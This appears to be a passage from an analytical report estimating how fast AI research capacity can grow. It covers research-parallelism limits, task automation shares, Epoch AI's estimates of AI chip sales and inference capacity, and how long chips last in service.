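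If AI copies duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ falls as AI takes over research. β stays the same because it is estimated from the past American record, so no fall in β offsets the lower λ. If AI did all research and λ were 0.5, with β still at 3.1, holding TFP growth at 1% would take 6.2% more AI researchers every year instead of 3.1%. Growth in compute and algorithms could easily supply that. For a century of progress in ten years, the number of AI researchers would have to grow at a continuous rate of 1.20 a year instead of 0.60, ending about 170,000 times as large instead of about 410 times.

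Even that may be too optimistic, because a constant λ implies that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. Trammell thinks this can't hold without limit. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. He proposes that effective research input is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that current tools and methods can use at once. Once research effort reaches that limit, more chips add nothing to research input until better methods raise the limit.

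The ceiling matters far more for the faster target. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of dividing up the work, and growth of 3% a year is well within past experience, while 83% a year is far outside it. He says researchers have barely studied how quickly the ceiling can rise. One experiment he suggests is to give ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work.

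### Can cleverer models stand in for more copies?

Forethought argues that making models smarter will often raise research effort more than doubling the number of copies would. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. If models improved in a similar way, AI research effort would grow faster than 25× a year.

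Tadepalli is more sceptical about trading one for the other. The standard idea production function adds up all research effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on tasks that AI can perform, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, so a cleverer model can substitute for more copies within a task but not across tasks.

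In Tadepalli's model, S = H + N is correct only when the share of tasks AI can perform is at least w. If AI is to supply 90% of research input at full value, it must be able to do at least 90% of the tasks. When it can do fewer, adding copies runs into a limit:

largest possible S = H ÷ (1 − a)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Suppose a, the share of research tasks AI can do, is one half. The effect of more chips then depends on σ, which measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is zero, no task can make up for another, and unlimited chips would only double research input. They would raise it 5.9-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, and about 59-fold at 0.83, the top of the plausible range. At the central value, the 410-fold increase needed for a century of progress in a decade would require AI to do about 90% of research tasks, even with unlimited chips.

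Gains in capability alone can also raise research input only so far. If models learned to do every research task while chips and efficiency stayed the same, the same amount of AI labour would spread over more tasks, and research input could never exceed H + N. Raising N would take more chips or better algorithms.

Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to find out which of the two is more likely to hold research back. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. If research work has the same mix of task lengths as METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 80% of them, extra research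 effort raised AI labour per chip more slowly than it raised the limit set by capability.

These figures come from software and AI research. In laboratory sciences, people will probably keep a larger share of the tasks for longer, so AI capability is more likely to be the limit there. Where AI can already do most of the tasks, the tighter limit is how many AI researchers can be run, which depends on how fast chips accumulate and algorithms improve.

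## How fast is the world's stock of AI chips growing?

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, so any figure for the world's stock is an estimate. The main public source is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that goes back to 2022 and covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. These chips provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. The database leaves out chips from smaller programmes, such as those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

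To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion rate is a chip's peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, divided by the H100's. Developers widely use this low-precision format both to train models and to run them. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak comes from a specification sheet, and real performance also depends on memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training and less accurate for running finished models.

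### From company accounts to chip counts

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes a different method for estimating each designer's sales, depending on what outsiders can learn about the company. The sales figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates from January 2026.

| Designer | Main evidence | Sold in July–September 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its revenue divided by estimated prices, checked against the shipments it has disclosed | 2.4 million |
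| Google | Revenue of Broadcom, its manufacturing partner, divided by an estimated price per chip | 0.8 million |
| Amazon | Size of known data centres, and later Amazon's own disclosures | 0.4 million |
| AMD | Its revenue divided by estimated prices | 0.2 million |
| Huawei | Estimates by outside analysts | 0.1 million |

Estimating Google's chip count from financial accounts takes several steps. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. Its executives have said that 65% to 70% of such revenue comes from custom AI chips and the rest from networking equipment, which puts chip revenue at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. You et al. use press reports to estimate how much of that came from Google. They then work out what a TPU costs to make, add Broadcom's likely profit margin to get the price, and divide Google's spending by that price to get the number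 of chips.

AMD reports a single revenue figure for AI chips and ordinary server processors, so You et al. work from its statement that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). You et al. use a figure close to SemiAnalysis's because its work was far more detailed.

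Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for most of its estimates, and the top of an interval is typically twice the bottom. The intervals can be too narrow. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. It knew of about 1.3 million in two large data centres and judged that these were about half of the total. After Amazon disclosed some volumes, Epoch AI cut the estimate to 1.4 million in March 2026, well below the original range, according to its *Changelog*. In January 2026, it had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, after experts persuaded it that Google had moved to newer chips faster than it had assumed.

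Neither revision changes the overall estimate much. The Trainium2 cut removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly 4% of the total at the time. Epoch AI had already called its Amazon estimate the least certain, and it is most confident in its estimate for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the capacity. An error in the total also leaves the growth rate unchanged if it is the same percentage every year.

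### Chips sold and chips running

The database was first released on 8 January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*) and showed cumulative sales of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, even without the servers and buildings around them. The sales total left out the last months of 2025 because Nvidia's latest accounts ended in October. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave a figure of about 20 million for the end of 2025.

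Some of those 20 million were still in boxes or half-built data centres. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that hardware took about three months to install, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, well before any data centre receives them. If the total delay from sale to use is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it is two quarters, about 12 million were running.

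A constant delay between sale and installation lowers the number of chips running but not its growth rate. If capacity grows 2.5× a year, a one-quarter delay keeps the running stock at 80% of chips sold, and a two-quarter delay keeps it at 63%. Shortening the delay from two quarters to one would raise growth only temporarily, adding a one-time 26% to the running stock.

Epoch AI reported in November that computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, had grown 2.6× in a year. Extrapolating at that rate from the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 gives about 40 million sold by autumn 2026, with somewhat over 30 million running if chips start running a quarter after they are sold.

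### Production sets the pace

Compute production is the capacity added in a period, and the compute stock is everything added so far, minus what has worn out. The two can grow at different rates for a few years. In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. It presented this as growth in total available capacity, but a trend in quarterly sales measures growth in production.

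The 3.3× figure averages over very fast growth in 2023 and slower growth since. According to Epoch AI's newer fit, published on 29 October 2026, production grew roughly 6× in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. The newer rate is the better guide to the next few years, because the 2023 surge started from a very small base.

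Without retirements, the stock's growth rate is this year's production divided by the stock. This rate rises when production grows faster than the stock, falls when production grows more slowly, and stays constant only when both grow at the same rate. Over time, the stock's growth rate therefore approaches that of production.

The stock's growth rate is now falling toward that of production. On Epoch AI's January figures, the stock more than quadrupled in 2024, although part of that jump arose because the database includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. It tripled in 2025, when production was 2.7 times that of 2024. About 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold that year. If production grew 2.5× a year from here, the world would add about 33 million in 2026, 81 million in 2027 and 203 million in 2028, and the stock would grow 2.6×, 2.55× and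 2.5× in those years. By the end of 2028, 60% of the stock would be less than a year old, so it would matter little how soon older chips wear out.

If the share of chips doing research stays constant, growth of 2.5× a year is more than enough to hold the pace of discovery steady once AI supplies a tenth of research input. If AI starts at 1% of research input, the same growth would also be enough for a century of progress in ten years at Tadepalli's central rate of algorithmic improvement, but not quite enough at the lowest estimate.

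### Is growth still slowing?

Epoch AI found some evidence that production growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It could also be a lull between two generations of chips. Each new generation tends to provide much more capacity per chip, so quarterly totals rise in steps. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

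Google's chips show such a step. A week after publishing its fit, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom's TPU shipments had doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones. Compared with the January 2026 estimate for the third quarter of 2025, shipments grew about 2.5× over the year, which matches the recent trend.

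Broadcom's orders show no sign of a slowdown either. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third quarter of 2026, more than triple that of a year earlier, and that it expected $21.7 billion the next quarter. But Broadcom also sells to companies other than Google, and Nvidia contributes far more to the world total, so the first quarters of Nvidia's Rubin sales will be a better test of whether growth is slowing.

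### More money and better chips

Production can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more capacity. Most of the spending comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. According to Epoch AI, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

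Spending growth of 1.7× a year and a 1.3× annual gain from better chips multiply to 2.2× a year. In continuous rates, spending contributes 0.53 and better chips 0.26, so spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth. Epoch AI found a similar split in an earlier study of the leading AI supercomputers. Their performance doubled every nine months (2.5× a year) and their hardware cost every thirteen (1.9× a year), which leaves about 1.3× a year from better hardware.

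But production grew 2.7× in 2025, faster than the 2.2× trend, probably partly because Nvidia's customers switched generations in a short time. In the database, an H100 costs about $25,000, while a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, costs about $37,000 and does 2.5 times the work. The gain in computing power per dollar is close to 30% a year over the roughly two years between the two chips, but buyers received much of it at once. Averaged over all the Nvidia chips in the database, the price of one H100-equivalent fell from about $26,000 in 2024 to $17,500 in the first three quarters of 2025, so a dollar bought 48% more capacity. Combined with 1.7× growth in spending, that gives growth of about 2.5×. In a year with no new generation, growth would fall below the trend.

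Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of spending on chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that AI servers accounted for only 33% of Amazon's capital spending in 2024, 42% of Google's, 50% of Meta's and 55% of Microsoft's. If companies move money from other projects to AI servers, chip purchases can grow faster than total capital spending for a while. It is less clear how long total capital spending can keep growing by 70% a year, since it already approaches 1% of world output.

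### The AI companies' share

The developers that do the most AI research have been gaining chips faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to about 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to serving customers.

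Epoch AI's central estimates for the five largest developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 38% to 51% of all the chips then running, depending on how long chips take to install. The rest are used for other companies' models and for older tasks such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

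Compute for research could therefore outgrow the world stock for some years, as it could if the share of compute used for research rose. Epoch AI illustrates this with the two fastest-growing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they hold 20% of the stock and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The continuous growth rate of their compute is then 0.29 a year higher than the world's, but only until there are no more chips to rent from others. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the world's.

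### What a 2025 forecast got wrong

Dean wrote his forecast in April 2025 to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research within a few years. He expected the world's stock to grow about 2.25× a year through 2027, with better chips contributing 1.35× and a larger number of chips 1.65×. He thought advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory would limit the number of chips. The leading suppliers planned to expand both by about 1.6× a year. Dean guessed they would manage 2×, then lowered his estimate because newer chips are harder to make.

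| H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Produced in 2024 | 5 million | About 5 million |
| Produced in 2025 | 11 million | About 13 million |
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | About 7 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million | About 50 million if production grows 2.5× |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable. Dean defines an H100-equivalent by operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which gives nearly the same result for most chips. He also leaves out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as the H100. His figure for the existing stock was higher than Epoch AI's, which makes his growth rate for 2025 look lower. Even so, production grew 2.7× that year, compared with the 2.2× he forecast.

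Dean was right about the bottleneck. Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that packaging and memory, not the supply of processors, had limited AI chip production in 2025. But Dean was wrong about how much buyers would spend and how much capacity they would get for it. He forecast that total spending on AI data centres would grow by about 50% a year, while the hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70%.

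Dean expected the supply of silicon wafers to become the limit after 2027. AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023, so their production could grow for several years by taking capacity from phones and other products. Once AI chips use a large part of those lines, further growth requires new factories. Dean thought the number of chips made each year would then grow about 1.25× a year instead of 1.65×. If chips kept improving at 1.35× a year, compute production would grow about 1.7× a year.

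## How fast is the capacity to run AI models growing?

H100-equivalents measure how many operations chips can do each second, but the number of AI researchers those chips can run also depends on how quickly the chips can read data from memory. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. A rack of the newer version, the GB300, does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as a rack of the older GB200. Both racks read data from memory at 576 terabytes a second, so work limited by memory speed runs no faster on the newer one.

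### Reading the input and writing the output

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of answering a request, called prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. They load the model's parameters from memory once and use them thousands of times, so they spend nearly all their time on arithmetic. They also store intermediate results for every token, known as the KV cache, so they don't have to process the same text again.

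In the second stage, decode, the chips write the output one token at a time. For each token, they must load the model's numbers again and read back the KV cache, but they do the arithmetic for only one token. Speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can move from memory each second. Companies serve many users at once so that each time the chips load the model, they can produce a token for every user.

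### How much text could the world's chips write?

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla used this to estimate world capacity. They assumed that all 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity, ran one model, Kimi K2.6. This open model has a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are used to process any one token. They also required that every user receive at least 35 tokens a second.

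The table gives their times for one GB200 rack serving B users at once, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request.

| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Moving data (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Both stages | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 milliseconds are spent reading the model's weights. At half a byte each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack reads in 0.87 milliseconds, once for each of the 1,000 output tokens. Each user's KV cache is about 280 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds another 0.5 milliseconds per user.

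While the chips wait for memory during decode, they can do the arithmetic for the next batch's prefill. The time per batch is then the larger of the two totals in the last row. With 100 users, moving data takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 150, so the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, both take 1.3 seconds and output reaches about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding users beyond that slows the service for everyone without raising total output.

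A common technique called speculative decoding reduces the time spent waiting for memory. A small model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This triples decoding speed for a given number of users but does not speed up prefill, so overall output rises 1.6-fold to 2-fold.

Real systems fall well short of such calculations. Emberson and Sevilla calibrated theirs on 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as an open, vendor-neutral benchmark. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Even the largest runs used systems much smaller than a full rack,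 so the final figures extrapolate beyond the measurements.

| Input tokens per request | Output of all Blackwell chips (tokens a second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Making the input 16 times as long cuts the output 40-fold. The model relates each token to the tokens before it, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the input's length. Even at the lowest estimate, the chips would run about 14 million streams of text at 35 tokens a second. However, a stream of text is not equivalent to a researcher, and the estimate assumes that no chips are used for training.

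The lowest figure is probably too low for AI agents, systems that work through a long task in many steps. The calculation treats each request as a single exchange with entirely new input, but an agent rereads mostly the same text at each step. SemiAnalysis describes this reuse as extremely high. At 500 million tokens a second, a rack spends about 96 milliseconds on each 1,000-token answer, mostly on prefill. If the KV cache for 128,000 tokens were already in memory, reading it 1,000 times would take about 26 milliseconds at the calibrated bandwidth. Allowing for the minimum speed per user, output could be two or three times as high. Memory therefore matters more than arithmetic for agents. Long conversations also fill up memory, which forces companies to move part of the cache to slower storage.

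### Growth for a model of fixed size

Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the world's arithmetic capacity grows 3.4× a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1×. Over the long term, whichever grows more slowly limits output. They found that the capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4× a year for both short and long inputs.

An estimate of 3.4× a year is probably too high for the next few years, because Epoch AI's newer trend for chip production is only 2.5× a year. If arithmetic is the slower-growing factor and continues to grow 2.5× a year, the capacity to run a fixed model can't keep growing 3.4×.

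### The Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by operations per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Nine days later, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) applied the index to the chip sales data and found that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6× in a year, faster than the 2.6× for 8-bit arithmetic.

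The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) puts one-year growth in the total capacity of AI chips at 4.6×, with a 90% range of 4.2× to 5.1×. It compares all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all chips sold up to the same quarter of 2026. The index behind this estimate measures roughly how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new ones, so there is little prefill and a large cache to hold and read.

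Most of the difference comes from Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73% of the capacity for agent work but only 50% of peak arithmetic. By Li's index, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, does eight times as much agent work as an H200, a chip from the generation before. Google's TPU v7 supplied another 14% of the capacity for agent work.

The index describes what hardware could do with good software. In a test on Kimi K3, a newer model, the Blackwell GB300 delivered about half its modelled output. That lowers the growth rate only if Blackwell falls further short of its modelled output than other chips do. If Blackwell delivered half its modelled output, other chips delivered all of theirs, and no Blackwell chips had been sold by mid-2025, growth would be about 2.9× instead of 4.6×. The true figure should be well above 2.9×, because Blackwell was already selling in volume by mid-2025.

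Software for a new chip also improves after launch. According to The Decoder, Nvidia reported that its GB300 racks ran the model DeepSeek-R1 2.7 times as fast as six months earlier, purely through better software. The index excludes such gains, which avoids counting them twice, because the formula for effective AI researchers already includes them under algorithmic efficiency.

Measurements could eventually replace the modelled figures. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents on a real system and counts how many agents the system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. It reports the result per megawatt, which is the relevant unit if electricity is scarcer than chips.

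### Can agent capacity keep outgrowing arithmetic?

The gap between 4.6× and 2.6× is set to narrow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions kept growing 3.3× a year, total agent capacity would grow about 3.6× over the following year and 3.4× the year after.

The next chips will probably slow growth in agent capacity further. In *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, Epoch AI expects agent capacity per chip to rise about 2.2× from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, after 8× for the step before. Arithmetic speed improves by more than 2.2×. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists Rubin at 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 3.3 times the GB300's 15, and at 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 2.75 times the GB300's 8.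 As Rubin replaces Blackwell in new sales, agent capacity could therefore grow more slowly than arithmetic capacity. The gap may be smaller in 8-bit operations, the unit behind the 2.6× figure.

Chip designers can shift the balance back towards memory if customers want it. Google now makes separate chips for training and for running models. The chip for running them, the TPU 8i, has 1.3 times the memory bandwidth of the training chip and 0.8 times the arithmetic. Google has also announced a version for long agent tasks that puts two 8i chips in one package, but it has not given a shipping date. A shift to specialised chips could widen the gap again for a while, but once most chips have the right balance for agents, both kinds of capacity have to grow together.

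### Supply and the demand for tokens

Research competes for this capacity with every other use of AI, including search summaries and training new models. Emberson and Sevilla argue that total demand is growing roughly 10× a year, much faster than supply. Google has put its traffic at about 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the analysis firm Exponential View estimates 5 billion for all providers together. Both totals have been growing about tenfold a year and probably include input as well as output tokens.

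Their other evidence comes from heavy users. Reports suggest some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day if there were 25 input tokens for each output token. Roughly 14 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it at rates between Meta's and Apple's, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The top of that range is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply for requests with 128,000 input tokens, but a fifth of what they could supply for requests with 8,000.

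Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that these proxies are weak. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth comes from small, cheap models, and price changes have affected how much people use. The Apple figure is a spending limit, which may be far above typical use. More tokens also don't necessarily mean more work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, raised tokens per task faster than token prices fell.

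The totals for Google and for all providers have a more basic problem as evidence of a shortage, because they count tokens that chips did produce. If output grew tenfold while the capacity to run a fixed model grew 3.4×, the remaining factor of about three must have come from smaller models, better software or chips moved from other uses. Companies' behaviour is better evidence of scarcity. Anthropic, for example, has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at quieter times. If large models become scarce, their price will rise, and a laboratory with a fixed budget will be able to run fewer AI researchers than the chip figures suggest.

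### What this means for the number of AI researchers

If the model's size, its efficiency, and the share of capacity used for research all stay constant, the number of effective AI researchers grows as fast as the capacity to run the model.

| Measure of capacity | Growth a year | Continuous rate | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, all chips sold | 2.6× | 0.96 | 2.4 years |
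| Agent work, newly sold chips | 3.3× | 1.19 | 1.9 years |
| Fixed model, Emberson and Sevilla | 3.4× | 1.22 | 1.9 years |
| Agent work, all chips sold | 4.6× | 1.53 | 1.5 years |

The index is the best guide to how fast the capacity to run AI researchers will grow, because they would work much as today's coding agents do, with long contexts and many steps. But part of its 4.6× growth came from a change of chip generation, and the industry is unlikely to repeat a change that large. About 3× a year, a continuous rate of 1.10, is a reasonable guess for the next two years. Adding Tadepalli's 0.92 for better algorithms gives 2.02, or 7.5× a year. This is somewhat above the 6.3× a year that results from combining the same algorithmic gains with 2.5× annual growth in chip arithmetic.

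Even without algorithmic improvements, 3× annual growth in computing power is five times the rate needed to keep the pace of discovery steady when AI supplies a tenth of research input. If that growth lasted ten years, it would also be enough for a century of progress in a decade if AI started at a tenth of research input, but not quite enough if AI started at 1%. These comparisons assume that AI can do enough of the research tasks, which may not be true of a model that never improves.

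Developers may also prefer larger models, and a model with twice as many parameters needs roughly twice the arithmetic and memory traffic for each token. If capacity tripled every year while the models used for research doubled in size, the number of copies would grow only 1.5× a year, a continuous growth rate of 0.41 per year. That would still hold the pace of discovery steady from a 10% share, but a century of progress in ten years would require each copy of the larger model to do much more research than a copy of the smaller model.

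## What do chip failure and replacement do to the stock of AI researchers?

Each AI chip that leaves service reduces the number of AI researchers that can run, so part of each year's chip production only replaces losses. The size of that part depends on how long chips last, and people who disagree about this often mean different things by a chip's life. It can end when the chip physically fails, when the chip still works but earns less than it costs to run (economic obsolescence), or when the years over which its owner expenses the purchase price have passed (the end of its accounting life). A chip can keep running models after its accounting life ends, so only failure and obsolescence shrink the stock of researchers.

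### How often chips fail

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia chips in data centres provided about 4 million H100-equivalents of capacity, after subtracting those that had probably failed. It assumed that chips last five years on average, which is roughly the geometric mean of the times between failures on two systems. On Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, each GPU had a failure about every 2.9 years. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or one per chip about every nine years.

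Both figures include failures from which a chip can recover, so the true lifespans are probably longer. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives replacement rates for Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its technicians replaced 0.36% of its A100s (Nvidia's chip from 2020) and 0.82% of its H100s per year. But that is only six chips in all, two of them H100s. With so few, the true H100 rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year, which is still far below one chip in five.

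Titan was probably an exception. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) covers over 100,000 years of combined GPU running time and describes three rounds of repairs, including one to the GPU circuit boards. The machine held 18,688 GPUs at a time. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 30,000 served in it over nearly seven years. The laboratory must have replaced at least 11,000, or about 11 for every 100 years of running time.

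Min and colleagues followed 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 had one of the two main kinds of failure, a memory error or a lost connection to the computer's main processor. Earlier work had traced both to faulty resistors on the boards. Heat also affected how well the GPUs survived. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same records, shows that GPUs in the hotter top cage of a cabinet survived less well than those in the bottom cage.

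Later chips at Oak Ridge did far better. Zeoli reports that the laboratory ran 27,756 Nvidia V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and that only 0.4% ever had a double-bit memory error. The share was 16% for the older batch of chips on Titan.

Even repairable failures reduce capacity while a chip is out of action. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used two and a half years of error records to project that large systems need 5% to 20% more chips than the work requires. If each GPU were available 99.9% of the time, they would need only a quarter as many extra chips. For a given total number of chips, setting aside these spares reduces the number of AI researchers by up to a sixth, but it doesn't change their growth rate if the share of spares stays constant.

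### The five or six years in company accounts

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains the accounting with a $40,000 chip. If its owner assumes a four-year life, the chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses. If the owner assumes eight years, it adds $5,000 a year and reported profits are higher, although the chip is the same.

Technology companies now assume that their servers last longer than they once did. Amazon raised its assumption from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Google and Microsoft now assume six years, Meta five and a half and Amazon five, according to *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous compilation. Amazon had assumed six but shortened the life of some AI hardware, citing the faster pace of technology. Meta lengthened its assumption in January 2025, which cut its depreciation for that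 year by $2.92 billion, according to Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026).

The investor Michael Burry considers such long lives a fraud. He estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the assumed lives reasonable but objects that American accounting rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of a data centre separately, or to correct earlier years when they change their estimates.

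AI companies' use of chips doesn't depend on who is right about accounting life. If Microsoft halved the accounting life of its chips, it would still have just as many. But its reported profits would fall, which can make it harder to finance the next purchase.

### When a working chip stops paying

In *Lifespan of AI Chips* (October 2025), Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that AI chips have much shorter useful lives, of one to three years. Part of his evidence is an unnamed Google architect's statement that GPUs survive one to two years under a normal AI workload and three at most. The replacement records contradict this, as does Google executive Amin Vahdat, who is cited in BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* as saying that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are still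 running at 100% utilisation.

Kshirsagar's argument from obsolescence is stronger. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run models four to five times as fast as the H100, so owners of older chips have to compete with much cheaper computation. He looked for this effect in rental prices in a follow-up two months later, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. An H100 had once cost over $8 an hour to rent, but by 17 December 2025 it cost $2.10, and an A100 cost $1.35. He concluded that rents barely covered operating costs. He argued that once Blackwell was widespread, running H100s in data centres short of power would make no sense at any rent.

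Rents for older chips rose in 2026 even as Blackwell spread. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that since January rents had risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, a later chip of the same generation, and that even the A100 had become more expensive to rent. The figures come from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that every chip it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than a steady six-year decline would imply.

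In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Rents for the H100 and H200 were still rising in the last week of November, when the rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, reached $9.52 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

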